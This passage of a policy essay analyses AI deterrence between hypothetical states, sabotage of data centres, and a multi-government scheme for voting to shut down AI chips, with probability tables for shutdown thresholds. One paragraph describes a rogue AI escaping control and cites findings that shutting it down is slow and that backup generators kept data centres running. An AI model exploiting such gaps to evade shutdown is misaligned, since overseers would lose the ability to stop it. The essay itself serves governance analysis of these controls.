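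Oscar Delaney of IAPS has put numbers on these doubts. In the case he considers, the United States leads and China threatens. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI development by at least six months through attacks. If that happened too, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together these make

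0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

These estimates are one researcher's judgements. Even if each step had an 80 percent chance of success, the threat would have only about a 51 percent chance of working, because all three steps must succeed. Arland and Borovia must also each be able to deter the other. If only Arland's threat were believable, Borovia would have to wait while Arland was free to activate its system.

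The threat of retaliation can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that sabotaging an American AI project was more dangerous than leaving it alone. Hendrycks and Khoja use a very similar American threat to show that vague warnings deter. If they are right, that threat may also deter the attacks that MAIM relies on, at least those that would damage the power grid.

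An attack meant to be limited could also lead to war. AI companies' data centres serve hospitals, banks and armies as well as researchers, so the victim may think its rival is attacking the whole country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". On the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace while leaders on both sides were trying to avoid a war. A saboteur who had not heard that negotiations were going well could create a similar danger.

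Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself would bring these dangers and that an agreed ladder would reduce them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, noting that a race also raises the risk of escalation. MAIM may well be safer than an unrestrained race. But Arland and Borovia have stopped racing, and standing plans to sabotage each other's data centres would give both a new reason to fear a surprise attack. This is one reason Mazarr prefers mutual restraint. The plans are worth that risk only if one of the two states would probably cheat without them.

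### Giving many states a switch

A multi-sovereign version of MAIM, proposed in 2026, would spread the power to stop dangerous AI among many governments. An international body would gather most of the world's advanced chips in a few monitored sites, far from cities, and develop AI there. If a member broke the rules, the body could reduce its access to AI models and eventually to computing power. Members could also shut down chips remotely if perhaps 30 percent of them voted for it. As a last resort, any state with the means could attack a site by itself, even if someone had taken control of the international body.

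The body would keep developing AI, so its members would have to change its task before it could support a permanent standoff. It might then keep the chips that run each state's defensive system and refuse to train any larger system.

How many votes a shutdown should take depends on which error is worse. Suppose there are thirty members. Each has a 1 percent chance per year of voting for a shutdown by mistake. When a breach is real, each has a 40 percent chance of voting for one, since some governments will miss the evidence and others will be afraid of the offender. If they decide independently, the results are:

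| Votes needed | Mistaken shutdown in a given year | Shutdown after a real breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | Almost certain |
| 9 | Almost impossible | 91% |
| 16 | Almost impossible | 10% |

Giving every member its own switch would therefore cause frequent false alarms, while a majority rule would let most cheats escape. A threshold of about 30 percent limits both problems. It also gives Cassia some influence over Arland and Borovia, which Cassia lacks when those two bargain alone.

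The risk of a mistaken shutdown is low only if members make mistakes independently. If all thirty read the same faulty intelligence report and it is as convincing as a real breach, the chance that at least nine of them vote for a shutdown is again 91 percent. Governments might also have reasons unrelated to AI to vote for a shutdown. Borovia could persuade eight allies to help it turn off the chips that run Arland's shield, just before an attack. The members could exempt those chips, but then Arland might use them to train an AGI.

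A vote also has to lead to an actual shutdown. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) find that even the United States could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system on its own territory. Unless companies acted voluntarily, officials would probably have to go to court, and they might not know where the system was running. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup generators. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to stop it. Switches built into the chips might be faster, but Arland would have to let foreign governments control them.

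Gathering the chips in a few places makes them easier to watch and also easier to seize. If one country seized the sites on its territory, others could seize their own in reply, as the American planners of 1946 intended for nuclear plants, but that would do little to protect them if the first country could start an AGI within hours.

Each member's right to attack on its own causes the most trouble. This right protects members if someone captures the international body. The proposal allows an attack only after milder measures have failed, but each state would judge for itself whether they had. If five members have the missiles to destroy a site, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years is about 39 percent. Requiring nine votes for a shutdown doesn't reduce this risk, because a member can attack without a vote.
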